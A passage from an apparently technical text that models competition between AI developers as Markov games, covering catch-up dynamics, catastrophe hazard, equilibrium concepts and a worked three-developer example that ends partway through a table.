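G is laboratory 1's lead, G′ is its lead in the next period, x₁ and x₂ are how far training moves laboratories 1 and 2 forward, and μ is the share of the gap that imitation closes. Suppose a period is a quarter of a year, μ is 0.25, the lead starts at 8, and a laboratory that trains moves forward by 1.

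| Quarter | Both train | Only the leader trains | Only the follower trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.3 | −0.2 |

The lead shrinks when both developers train equally. To keep it at 8, the leader would have to out-train its rival by μG = 2 every quarter. If the leader advances by 1 each quarter and its rival does no training, the lead still shrinks towards (x₁ − x₂)/μ = 4, where imitation removes as much each quarter as training adds.

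Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a continuous-time version of this rule. The leader advances at speed ν. The follower advances at speed a through its own research and also closes a share δ of the gap G each month by learning from the leader. The gap changes at the rate ν − a − δG, and it settles at (ν − a)/δ if ν ≥ a. A slower leader loses its lead if both keep going for long enough.

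The equation has a less obvious consequence for a leader that stops. The follower then needs

(1/δ) ln(1 + δG₀/a)

months to draw level, where G₀ is the gap at the moment of stopping. Suppose that the follower was keeping pace, was six months behind, and got four fifths of its progress from the leader. We might expect it to catch up in six months, but it needs about twelve, because there is less and less left to copy as it gets closer. Gan takes the six and twelve months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits δ to them, which gives 10.6 percent a month. Nobody has measured this number directly.

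There is some evidence for catch-up in general. Raman and colleagues compared how much each developer's new releases on LM Arena improved in a field with how far the developer had been behind the best rival. A gap that was 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement, and the relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. The gaps between the leading model and those ranked 10th, 20th and 50th shrank by 53, 61 and 66 percent between July 2024 and September 2026. We cannot use the ratio of 0.48 as a value for μ, because it applies to a release and not to a fixed period, and it doesn't separate copying from other reasons why a developer might improve faster where it is weak. Raman and colleagues' own model produces catch-up without any copying, because a developer that lags in a field still has easy improvements to make there. This matters for policy because tighter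 secrecy would slow a follower that copies but not one that is making easy improvements of its own.

### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

Neither rule explains what determines a developer's own speed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives it from compute and from the help that AI gives to AI research. Capability F runs from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. It grows at the rate

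dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

K is the lab's compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share of it that the lab spends on capability research. The exponent ε is 0.5, so a lab has to quadruple its research compute to double its rate of progress. The factor φ(F) represents the feedback from AI to AI research. It rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1, so the same compute produces ten times as much progress at F = 1 as at F = 0.

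With half of its compute in research, a lab's capability rises from 0 to 1 in 18 months, taking about 15 months for the first half of the scale and 3 for the second. By the end, research compute has grown eightfold, which multiplies the speed of progress by about 2.8, and the feedback multiplies it by another 10. If the lab halves its research share, it reaches 1 after 22.1 months, only about 4 months later, because it has more compute by the time it reaches each level of capability.

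Safety knowledge, which Gan calls S (not the set of states here), grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ × y(s),

where s is the share of compute for safety research and σ is 0.086 a month. The function y(s) equals 1 at the normal share of 5 percent. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the share, so a lab that raises its share from 5 to 20 percent learns 1.5 times as fast.

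Capability and knowledge together determine the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives if none has happened yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having a system of capability F in use. It accumulates with every month that the system exists. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet. It accumulates with every unit of capability the lab gains, no matter how long the gain takes. The last factor reduces both hazards as safety knowledge grows. A year of safety research at the normal share adds 1.03 units of knowledge, which multiplies the hazard at any given capability and speed by 0.36.

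A lab that pauses therefore avoids the step hazard but not the state hazard, while one that only slows down is exposed to the state hazard for longer. Let h be 0.02 a month and k be 0.4 per unit of capability (invented values), and suppose a lab wants to advance by 0.1 units. If it takes two months, the state and step hazards each come to 0.04. If it takes four months, the step hazard is still 0.04 but the state hazard is 0.08. What the lab learns on the way lowers the totals to about 0.073 for the fast advance and 0.102 for the slow one, so the slow advance is still more dangerous.

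But the slower lab begins the next stretch with two more months of safety knowledge, which cuts the hazard from then on by 16 percent. If nothing else about the path changes, the delay reduces total risk when the hazard still ahead is more than about 0.18. Whether slowing down helps therefore depends on how much hazard remains and how fast safety research proceeds. In Gan's calibrated model, a lab that learned nothing about safety would always increase its risk by slowing down.

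In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on D, the distance above safety, so there is no step hazard. At a given D, a firm that races is in no more danger at that moment than a firm that pauses. Knowledge in Gan's model depends on how much compute goes to safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's threshold does not.

### Catastrophe as an absorbing state

To put a hazard into a Markov game, we convert it into a probability for each period. If the hazard is λ throughout a period of length Δ, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is

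1 − e^(−λΔ).

With a hazard of 1 percent a month, the probability of a catastrophe is 11.3 percent over a year and 45 percent over five years. Multiplying 1 percent by the number of months would give 12 and 60 percent, which overstates the risk because a catastrophe can happen only once. If the hazard varies over time, we add it up over the period and use the total in place of λΔ.

From any state in which the developers are still in business, the game moves to the catastrophe with the probability just calculated, and otherwise follows the ordinary transitions. Because the catastrophe ends all payoffs, this risk has the same effect on a developer as lowering the discount factor from γ to γe^(−λΔ). The probability of catastrophe works like Shapley's stopping chance, except that it now depends on the developers' joint action.

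In Fudenberg and Koh's dynamics, the danger can recede slowly after firms stop racing. Suppose the hazard is 5 percent a year for each unit of distance above safety, g is 0.5, and two firms that start level at the threshold race for four years. D rises from 0 to 2, the accumulated hazard is 0.2, and the probability of a disaster is 18 percent. If both firms then pause, safety takes another four years to catch up, during which another 0.2 of hazard accumulates. The probability of a disaster over the full eight years is 33 percent.

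With several developers, a modeller has to decide how their hazards combine. Fudenberg and Koh's maximum implies that a second firm at the frontier adds no danger. In Gan's model of competing labs, any lab's system can cause a catastrophe, and each of N labs contributes 1/N of the hazard it would contribute alone. Gan's scenario has three labs and, based on the AI Futures Project's judgement, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. If one lab eliminated its own hazard and the other two changed nothing, the total would fall to 0.92 and the probability to 60 percent. Under the maximum, the same restraint would not reduce the hazard if the other two labs were level with that one.

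Using the maximum makes sense if the danger comes from crossing a level of capability that nobody knows how to control. If each lab's system could fail independently, the hazards should be added. The toy game added percentages instead, with 2 percent for the background risk and 8 for each racer. That is close enough for two racers (18 percent, against 17.3 from adding hazards), but for thirteen it gives an impossible 106 percent chance of catastrophe.

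### Discrete or continuous time

The toy game moves in periods, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any moment. The choice is partly one of convenience. *The Power Game* uses periods because its payoffs have a kink where the laboratories are level, and continuous-time methods that rely on derivatives fail there. With finitely many states and actions, a computer can search for an equilibrium.

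The length of a period is also an assumption about behaviour. If developers choose once a year, a developer that breaks an understanding with the others has a year's head start before they can respond. Long periods also hide changes in risk. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 29 percent over the first 15 months and, for a lab that survives them, 65 percent over the last three months. A model with a single 18-month period could not represent a decision to stop after month 15.

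Limiting the state to a finite list of values can also cause errors. Suppose the gap can only be 0, 5 or 10, it is now 10, and imitation would reduce it to 8. If we round to the nearest allowed value, the gap returns to 10 and the follower never catches up. A better method sends the gap to 10 with probability 0.6 and to 5 with probability 0.4, which is right on average but adds randomness. *The Power Game* describes a similar error with actions. If the benefit of training is x and its cost is x², a laboratory gains from training 0.5. But if the smallest nonzero amount the model allows is 2, training loses money, and the model wrongly predicts that nobody trains.

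Continuous time avoids these errors, but strategies that change abruptly may not determine what happens. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, each firm races unless its capability exactly equals the safety threshold, in which case it develops at speed g and so stays at the threshold. Suppose both firms start at 0, the threshold starts at 1, and g is 0.5. The firms reach the threshold after two years. They may then stay at it, as the strategies appear to require. But they may also race straight through it, because they are then at the threshold only for an instant, and their speed at a single instant doesn't affect their capability. Four years later, D is 0 on the first path and 2 on the second. Since the strategies are consistent with both paths, we cannot calculate their value.

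Dividing time into periods removes the ambiguity, but the prediction then depends on the period length, which has nothing to do with AI. With half-year periods, the firms land exactly on the threshold and stay there. With nine-month periods, they are below it after 18 months and above it after 27, so they never land on it and race for ever.

Fudenberg and Koh keep continuous time and add a rule about which paths to allow. At each state, a firm may use any average of the speeds that its strategy prescribes at or arbitrarily near that state. If this leaves several paths, each firm values the strategies by the path that is best for it, and an equilibrium outcome must be a single path that gives both firms those values. This resolves the mathematical problem, but only by adopting an optimistic convention. The problem is smaller when the firms' strategies correct overshooting. For example, if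 both firms pause whenever they are slightly above the threshold, they cannot race through it.

### Where the Markov assumption fails

The model assumes that the current state is enough to predict what comes next. Gan's work on agreements gives an example where the capability gap alone is not enough. Two countries stop capability research, so the gap between them stays fixed. If the follower secretly resumed on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed after one year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The gap is the same in all three cases, but the follower's research would be faster after a longer pause because compute keeps growing. We can fix the model by adding compute to the state, or by adding the date if compute grows on a known schedule. For a three-year pause modeled in monthly periods, adding the date multiplies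 the number of states by 36.

Recording the time left in each training run adds more states. In the earlier game with three developers and 500 states, if a run lasts three periods, each developer either has no run in progress or has one, two or three periods left. That is four possibilities for each developer and 64 for all three, so the game grows to 32,000 states. If runs also come in three sizes, it grows to 500,000.

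Delays between building an AI model and deploying it add even more states. In an extension of their game, Fudenberg and Koh let profit and risk depend on the capability a developer had some time ago, because a new AI model has no effect until it is deployed. The state must then include everything each developer has built since that time. With a delay of four quarters and a choice of three speeds in each quarter, one developer has 81 possible recent histories. Three developers have 531,441 possible combinations of histories, which would turn 500 states into more than 265 million.

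A modeller can often avoid recording four quarters of history by making the delay random. We record one internal and one deployed capability level for each developer, and give the internal model a 25 percent chance of release each quarter. The delay still averages four quarters, and with five capability levels the 500 states become at most 62,500. This is less realistic, because some models now come out after one quarter and others after three years.

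Changes in the rules of the game are harder to handle. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. As Gan notes, it sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, but its text mentions the possibility of turning the controls into law later. We could add a variable that records whether such a law exists, which only doubles the number of states, and let the chance of a law depend on how fast the developers race. But we would need to know that chance and how the law would change every later transition. Nobody has drafted such a law yet, so any numbers we put into the kernel would be guesses.

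## Solution concepts: what counts as a stable outcome

To predict what developers will do in a Markov game, we need a solution concept as well as the players, payoffs and transition kernel. A solution concept is a rule that picks out the combinations of policies that would last if the players reached them. Solution concepts differ in what they assume players can foresee, remember and promise, so the same game may have a safe outcome under one concept but not under another.

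### Two players with opposed interests

Suppose two players, A and B, have payoffs that always add up to zero. If both may randomise, the most A can guarantee itself equals the least to which B can hold A. This amount is the minimax value. To obtain it, A needs to know what B could do, but does not need to predict B's choice or trust B. The concept fits Mladenovic and colleagues' model with two developers but not with three, because three developers' payoffs do not add up to zero.

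In an example with invented numbers, A is ahead of B, and each period of the lead is worth 1 to A and −1 to B. Each period, A extends its lead in either coding or science, and B tries to copy A's work in one of the two. If B picks the same field as A, it catches up and the game ends. Otherwise the lead lasts another period. Both should choose each field with probability one half, because the other developer could exploit a predictable choice. The lead then has a one-half chance of lasting another period, so with a discount factor γ of 0.9, its value to A satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × V/2, and V is about 1.82.

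Shapley's method for games with many states turns a guess f at the states' values into a new guess Ψ(f). With "val" for the minimax value of a one-shot game, the rule is

Ψ(f)(s) = val [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) f(s′) ].

Sorin, in *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, calls Ψ the Shapley operator. It brings any two guesses closer together. If the guesses f and g differ by at most d in every state, the entries of the two one-shot games differ by at most γd, because each entry contains γ times an average of the guesses. A strategy that guarantees A some amount in one of these games guarantees it at least that amount minus γd in the other, so the games' values also differ by at most γd. In the example, the guesses 0 and 10 become 1 and 5.5, then 1.45 and 3.48, then 1.65 and 2.56. This shrinking makes the value unique.

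Mertens and Neyman proved that these games also have a robust value, equal to the limit of the discounted values as players become more patient and the discount rate goes to zero (described in Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2019, *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*). A modeller of two very patient, purely opposed rivals therefore does not need to know exactly how patient they are.

The argument for uniqueness fails for other payoffs. A one-shot game may then have several equilibria that give a player different amounts, so "val" no longer refers to a single number.

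### Nash equilibrium and empty threats

When payoffs do not add up to zero, the natural starting point is a Nash equilibrium in which each player chooses a whole policy, given the game's initial state. This assumes that each developer correctly anticipates the others' policies and that the developers cannot sign binding agreements.

A Nash equilibrium may rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose a small developer is deciding whether to compete at the frontier. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 5. If it enters, the incumbent can race, which leaves both with 0, or pace, which gives both 2. The incumbent announces that it will race if anyone enters, and the small developer stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither can gain by changing its policy alone. The small developer would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and as long as it stays out, the incumbent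 gets 5 whatever it plans to do after entry. But if the small developer did enter, the incumbent would get 2 by pacing and 0 by racing, so the small developer has good reason not to believe the threat.

### Markov perfect equilibrium

A Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE) excludes such threats because each policy must be a best response from every state, including states the players never reach. The incumbent's policy fails this requirement in the state after entry. In the only MPE of that game, the small developer enters and the incumbent paces.

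We can express the requirement one state at a time. For a given profile of Markov policies with values Vᵢ, let

Qᵢ(s,a) = rᵢ(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Vᵢ(s′).

Qᵢ(s,a) is what player i gets if the players choose the joint action a now and return to their policies from the next period. In each state s, these values form a payoff table. The policy profile is an MPE if, in every state, the actions it prescribes are a Nash equilibrium of that state's table. This Bellman-Nash condition combines the Bellman equation, which accounts for future payoffs through V, with Nash's requirement that no player can gain by changing only their own action.

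The condition covers only a change of action in a single period, after which the player returns to its policy. The one-shot deviation principle shows that checking these changes is enough. In the toy game with two developers, if both always pace, each has a value of 16.9. If A races once and then goes back to pacing, it gets 3 + 0.9 × 0.90 × 16.9, or about 16.7. Since A loses by racing once, it would also lose by racing for five periods, every other period, or forever.

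To see why, suppose A deviates for five periods. In the fifth period, A departs once from its policy and then returns to it, and we know that a single departure does not benefit A. A would therefore do at least as well to deviate for only four periods, and by the same argument for three, and so on down to none. A deviation that never ends cannot benefit A either, because discounting makes any gain in the distant future negligible. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* proves the principle with the Bellman optimality equation, which takes the maximum over actions. If no single change of action helps, the policy's value satisfies this equation, and only the best achievable value satisfies it.

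The principle greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed. In the earlier game with 500 states and 18 actions per developer, each developer has 18⁵⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies, a number with 628 digits. The one-shot test needs only 9,000 comparisons per developer, one for each action in each state.

### Why an equilibrium exists, and why there may be several

Fink's existence result covers every discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions, if the players may randomise. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009), in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, also credit Takahashi, who published separately in the same year, 1964. Fink's proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* gives a version that uses Brouwer's simpler theorem and an adjustment rule modelled on Nash's.

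Take any profile of Markov policies. For each player and state, calculate by how much each action beats the player's current value, and call this m(a), with m(a) = 0 if the action does no better. Then replace the probability π(a) of each action by

[ π(a) + m(a) ] / [ 1 + Σ m(b) ],

where the sum runs over all the player's actions b in that state. For example, suppose a developer races half the time, and racing beats its current value by 0.1 while pacing falls short. The new probability of racing is 0.6 / 1.1, or about 0.55.

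The rule maps each profile to a profile continuously, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. In an unchanged profile, no action does better than the player's current value. If one did, the denominator would be more than 1. Because the current value is an average over the actions in use, at least one of those actions does no better than average, and the rule would lower its probability, changing the profile. Since no single change of action helps, the unchanged profile is an MPE by the one-shot deviation principle.

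The proof applies only to finite games. Levy (2013), in *Discounted stochastic games with no stationary Nash equilibrium*, gives two examples with infinitely many states that have no equilibrium in stationary policies. When capability can take any value, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, we have to prove that an equilibrium exists in that specific model. If we divide capability into a finite number of levels, the proof guarantees an equilibrium, although the equilibrium may depend on how we draw the levels.

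The theorem does not establish how many equilibria there are. The toy game has several because what the developers expect to do in future determines the value of staying in business, and that value determines whether they race now. A single decision-maker would choose the better future, but neither developer can choose it alone.

### Strategies with a memory

Developers can also remember what their rivals did and respond to it. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), strategies may depend on the whole history, and no developer can gain by deviating after any possible history. This assumes that developers can observe enough of the past to act on it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) point out in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that every MPE is also an SPE, because a player whose rivals look only at the state gains nothing by looking at anything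 else. There are often many more SPEs than MPEs, because developers that remember the past can reward or punish each other for it.

Hörner and colleagues give an example in which players benefit from remembering past play. Player 1 acts in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. The active player can be selfish, which gives both players a payoff of 1, or generous, which gives the active player 0 and the other player 3. The game stays in the same state with probability 0.9 after a generous action and 0.1 after a selfish one. Selfishness therefore gives the active player a higher payoff now and makes it more likely that the other player will act next period. The active player could represent the developer currently making safety discoveries, and generosity could represent publishing them.

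With Markov policies, both players are always selfish and each earns 1 per period. If both were always generous, each would earn 0 in half the periods and 3 in the other half, or 1.5 on average. A grim trigger can support this outcome if the players see each other's actions. Both are generous until one is selfish, and from then on both are always selfish. The threat is credible because permanent selfishness is an equilibrium.

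Whether the trigger works depends on how patient the players are. A selfish action gives the active player 1 now and in every later period, for a total of 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.95, selfishness is worth 20 and continued generosity 23.75, so the player stays generous. When γ is 0.9, selfishness is worth 10 and generosity only 9.6, so cooperation collapses. The threshold for cooperation is γ = 10/11, or about 0.91.

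In Hörner and colleagues' own version, players see only the state. A quick change of state suggests a selfish action, but it also follows one generous action in ten, so a grim trigger would eventually punish a player who had acted generously. Hörner and colleagues show that very patient players can still get close to 1.5 each with more careful strategies. If both actions were equally likely to change the state, players could not detect a selfish action, and 1 each would be the only equilibrium payoff.

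### What the folk theorem does and does not cover

Results of this kind are called folk theorems. In a repeated game, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the toy game, A's minmax payoff is 7.6 in total value, because racing is the worst B can do to A. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) extended the theorem to games with changing states. Hörner and colleagues, as well as Fudenberg and Yamamoto, extended it further to such games in which players see only noisy public signals of what the others did.

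If the theorem applied to AI development, patient developers could sustain pacing. They could also sustain almost anything else, including long periods of racing, so the theorem would give no reason to expect restraint.

A more basic difficulty is that a catastrophe that ends all payoffs violates one of Fudenberg and Yamamoto's assumptions. They assume that the game is irreducible, meaning that no single player can prevent any state from recurring. They cite a model in which firms gain know-how by making sales and lose it by forgetting, so no position is permanent. To explain why the assumption matters, they use the extreme case of a one-shot game, which can be treated as the first period of a stochastic game that then moves to an absorbing state. However patient the players are, they cannot punish anyone after that first period.

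The toy game is less extreme, but it also limits how much weight a developer can give to future payoffs. Pacing carries a 2 percent risk of catastrophe, so even a perfectly patient developer would weight next period's payoffs by at most 0.98. The folk theorem describes what happens as this weight approaches 1, which it cannot do here. A grim trigger may still work between AI developers, but we have to check it with the actual payoffs and risks.

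How quickly developers can respond to each other also matters. Pęski and Wiseman (2015) study games in which players move often but the state changes rarely. Equilibrium payoffs in these games typically depend on the initial state, whereas in the irreducible games with very patient players they do not. Games with frequent moves and rare state changes seem closer to AI development, where a lab can change its plans within weeks but may take years to overcome a large deficit. The lab that starts ahead may then be able to insist on better terms in any understanding with its rivals.

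Grim triggers are also needlessly harsh, because everybody suffers forever after one violation. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015), in *Discounted Stochastic Games with Voluntary Transfers*, show that if players can pay each other money, simple strategies can achieve every payoff that is possible in a public equilibrium (one in which players respond only to what everybody can see), at any discount factor. Under these strategies, a player that accepts a temporary penalty gets better treatment afterwards. For example, an AI lab that broke an understanding might compensate the others and then rejoin it. This would require competing firms to pay each other for restraint, which competition authorities might object to.

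### Should the past matter?

Whether a model predicts restraint may therefore depend on whether it allows strategies with memory. Informally, a Markov strategy depends only on payoff-relevant past events, and *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) makes this idea precise. To identify those events, the paper groups histories into the broadest classes such that, if a player's rivals treat all histories in a class alike, the player faces the same decision problem after each of them.

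Much of the case for restricting players to Markov policies follows from the definition. A player has no reason to respond to an event that has changed nobody's payoffs or options if its rivals ignore it too. Under the restriction, behaviour depends on variables such as capability, compute and safety knowledge, which we can at least try to measure. If behaviour could depend on the past in any way, we could explain almost any outcome by assuming the right promises and grudges, and the model would lose most of its predictive power. Markov policies are also simpler to state and compute.

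*On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* cites Solan and Vieille for the further point that stationary equilibria avoid threats that players would not carry out. This is a good reason to prefer Markov perfect equilibrium to Nash equilibrium, but it does not count against a grim trigger, whose threats are also credible.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris defend Markov equilibrium on other grounds. They ask which equilibria are purifiable, meaning that the equilibria survive when each player's payoffs receive small shocks that the others cannot see. A player who is indifferent between two actions can choose based on how another player behaved earlier, but with the shocks the player is almost never indifferent, so the choice depends on the shock instead. In the games they study, where players move one at a time, every purifiable equilibrium is Markov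 if there is at most one long-run player. This result is hard to apply to AI, because several developers expect to be around for a long time and they all move at once.

The main objection to Markov strategies is that they rule out rewards and punishments for conduct that does not change the state. Suppose a lab breaks a promise to pace but its training run fails, so nobody's capability changes. Under Markov policies, its rivals must behave exactly as if it had kept its word, which real companies probably would not do. As Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge, punishments for conduct that does not change the state greatly expand the set of equilibrium outcomes. In the example with selfish and generous players, they raised the average payoff from 1 to 1.5.

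A modeller could make a grim trigger look like a Markov policy by adding a state variable that records whether anyone has broken a promise. Under Maskin and Tirole's definition, this variable does not belong in the state, because it records history without affecting any payoff or transition. It is legitimate if breaking a promise has material consequences, such as customers leaving or a regulator imposing inspections, but the model must then include those consequences.

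When modeling AI developers, it seems best to look for Markov perfect equilibria (MPEs) first and to treat punishment as an additional assumption. If pacing is an MPE, as in the toy game with γ at 0.9, developers need only expect each other to pace in future. If pacing is stable only because of a grim trigger, they must also notice violations, agree on what counts as one, and be willing to respond. Even when pacing is an MPE, developers may not pace, since the toy game also has an MPE in which both race.

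### Coordination through a mediator

So far, players have chosen their actions independently. A mediator can instead coordinate them by drawing a joint action at random from a distribution that everyone knows and telling each player only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey, given what its own instruction reveals about theirs.

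Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to launch a powerful system this quarter or wait. A single launch is profitable, but two at once would overwhelm everyone's defences. The payoffs are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 4, 4 | 2, 5 |
| A launches | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria without randomisation, in which one developer launches and the other waits. In a third, each waits with probability two thirds, so both launch at once one time in nine, and each earns 3.33 on average. If a public coin toss decides who launches, they never launch at once and each earns 3.5 on average.

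A mediator can do better by giving each developer a private instruction. It chooses with equal probability among "both wait", "only A launches" and "only B launches". If the mediator tells A to launch, A knows that B will wait, so A gets 5 by obeying and 4 by disobeying. If it tells A to wait, B is equally likely to be waiting or launching, so A gets 3 on average by obeying and 2.5 by launching. Both developers therefore obey, and each earns 3.67 on average. The instructions must be private because a developer that knew both had been told to wait would launch.

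To state the condition generally, let q(a) be the probability that the mediator draws the joint action a. In a given state of a Markov game, using the payoffs Qᵢ from the Bellman-Nash condition, obedience requires

Σ q(aᵢ,a₋ᵢ) [ Qᵢ(s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(s,a′ᵢ,a₋ᵢ) ] ≥ 0

for every instruction aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ, where the sum runs over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. Every Nash equilibrium passes this test, with a mediator whose instructions to one player reveal nothing about the others'. For AI developers, the mediator might be a regulator or an industry body that schedules large launches. It needs no power to punish, but it does need the developers' trust that it follows the announced distribution and keeps its instructions confidential.

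A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. Each player decides whether to follow the mediator before it hears its instruction, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed action. The condition is the same except that we add up the gains and losses over all instructions, so a player may accept the arrangement even if it would prefer to disobey some of them. With two actions, as in the launch example, the two concepts are equivalent, because a commitment to launch changes a developer's behaviour only when its instruction is to wait. With three or more speeds of development they can differ, and then someone has to enforce the arrangement after developers hear their instructions.

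Donmez and colleagues note that most work on learning in games with general payoffs looks for coarse correlated equilibria, because Nash equilibria are hard to compute. The amount of experience needed to learn such an equilibrium can grow with the largest number of actions any one player has (18 in the earlier three-developer game) instead of the number of joint actions (5,832). This makes the concept convenient for algorithms, but that convenience is weak evidence that rival companies would accept a mediator.

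### Moving first

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a policy first, and the other players observe it and choose best responses. The leader picks the policy that is best for it given those responses. With two players, if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader does at least as well as in its best MPE, because it could commit to its policy from that MPE.

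Commitment can help both players. In the toy game with γ at 0.9, A can commit to pacing, and B's best response is to pace too. Both get 16.9 and avoid the racing equilibrium without an agreement. In the launch example, however, the leader commits to launching and earns 5, while the follower waits and earns 2. Both developers would want to be the leader, and if both committed to launching, each would get 0.

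A commitment to pace does not always lead the rival to pace either. If γ is 0.5, B races whether A paces or races. A's best Markov commitment is then to race as well, so A gains nothing by moving first.

The concept also assumes that the leader cannot change its strategy later. A published safety policy that the developer can rewrite next year is closer to a forecast than a commitment. Developers can sometimes make commitments that are hard to reverse, for example by giving an outside body control over their chips. Publishing model weights is irreversible, since nobody can recall every copy.

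### The joint optimum

The joint optimum is the policy that a single decision-maker controlling all the developers would choose to maximize total value, V₁ + … + Vₙ. Finding it means solving an MDP in which each action is a joint action and the reward is the sum of the developers' payoffs. It is a benchmark rather than an equilibrium concept, because a developer may gain by deviating from it.

In the toy game, the two payoffs add up to 4 whatever the developers do, so the joint optimum is for both to pace, which carries the lowest risk. With γ at 0.9, pacing is also an equilibrium, and the developers need to coordinate on it. With γ at 0.5, pacing would give each developer 3.9, but the only MPE is for both to race, which gives each 3.4. Expecting each other to pace would not be enough to sustain pacing in that case, and the developers would need either different payoffs or a way to enforce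 an agreement.

The gap between an equilibrium and the joint optimum measures what the developers could gain by acting together. It leaves out gains and losses to everyone else, because the joint optimum maximises only the sum of the developers' payoffs. Two firms that maximised their joint profit might still accept a risk of disaster that the public would reject, and in an ordinary market they would cooperate to raise prices. A benchmark for society would also have to include the benefits and harms to everyone outside the game.

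## Solving the game: a three-developer example and the limits of computation

We can solve a small Markov game by hand. The example below has a frontier lab F, a hybrid developer H and an open-source project O. Its numbers are invented, so the results show how such a game works and are not estimates for real companies.

### The three-developer game

The game has three states. In T the developers are level in technology, in L the frontier lab leads, and X is a catastrophe after which everyone earns zero forever. Each period, F races or paces, H opens (releases its weights, at a cost of 1) or closes, and O builds on released weights (at a cost of 0.5) or rests. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The payoffs per period, before costs, are as follows.

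| State | F | H | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (level) | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| L (F leads) | 12 | 3 | 1 |

Racing carries a 2 percent chance of X, and pacing carries none. If there is no catastrophe, the next state is L with the probability given below and T otherwise.

| Current state and actions | F races | F paces |
|---|---|---|
| T, H closes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| T, H opens | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| L, H closes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
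| L, H opens, O rests | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| L, H opens, O builds | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When the developers are level, a release by H helps F pull ahead, because F can use H's work too. When F leads, a release helps the others catch up, especially if O builds on it. O's work has no effect in T, or in L if H has released nothing.

### Equilibrium 1: H opens when F leads

Suppose F always races. In T, H closes and O rests. In L, H opens and O builds. From either state, the next state is then L with probability one half, so F's values satisfy

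V(T) = 6 + 0.882 [0.5 V(L) + 0.5 V(T)]

V(L) = 12 + 0.882 [0.5 V(L) + 0.5 V(T)].

The factor 0.882 is 0.9 × 0.98, the discount factor times the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. The bracket is the same in both equations. If we call it m and average the two equations, we get m = 9 + 0.882m, so m = 9 / 0.118, or 76.27. Substituting m into the two equations gives F a value of 73.27 in T and 79.27 in L.

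H earns 3 in L and pays 1 to open, so its equations have 6 and 2 in place of 6 and 12. This gives an m of 4 / 0.118, or 33.90, and values of 35.90 and 31.90. O's equations have 3 and 0.5, which give an m of 14.83 and values of 16.08 and 13.58.

To check that this is a Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE), we let each developer change its action for one period in each state and then return to its policy. For example, if F paces once in T, it gets 6 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 79.27 + 0.9 × 73.27) = 72.48.

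| Developer and state | Change for one period | Value without the change | Value with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F in T | paces | 73.27 | 72.48 |
| F in L | paces | 79.27 | 78.48 |
| H in T | opens | 35.90 | 34.55 |
| H in L | closes | 31.90 | 31.49 |
| O in T | builds | 16.08 | 15.58 |
| O in L | rests | 13.58 | 13.42 |

Every change lowers the payoff of the developer that makes it, so by the one-shot deviation principle this is an MPE. F's decision is fairly close. Pacing for one period would avoid a 2 percent risk to a future worth 76.27, which adds 1.37 to F's payoff after discounting. But it would also lower F's chance of leading next period by 40 percentage points, and since being in L rather than T is worth 6, this subtracts 2.16 after discounting.

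### Equilibrium 2: H never opens

Now suppose that F always races, H always closes and O always rests. F keeps a lead with probability 0.9, so its equations become

V(T) = 6 + 0.882 [0.5 V(L) + 0.5 V(T)]

V(L) = 12 + 0.882 [0.9 V(L) + 0.1 V(T)].

Let D be V(L) − V(T). Subtracting the first equation from the second gives D = 6 + 0.882 × 0.4 × D, so D = 6 / 0.6472, or 9.27. The first equation then gives V(T) = (6 + 0.441 × 9.27) / 0.118, or 85.49, and V(L) is 94.77. For H, we replace 6 and 12 with 6 and 3, and for O, we replace them with 3 and 1.

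| Developer and state | Change for one period | Value without the change | Value with it |
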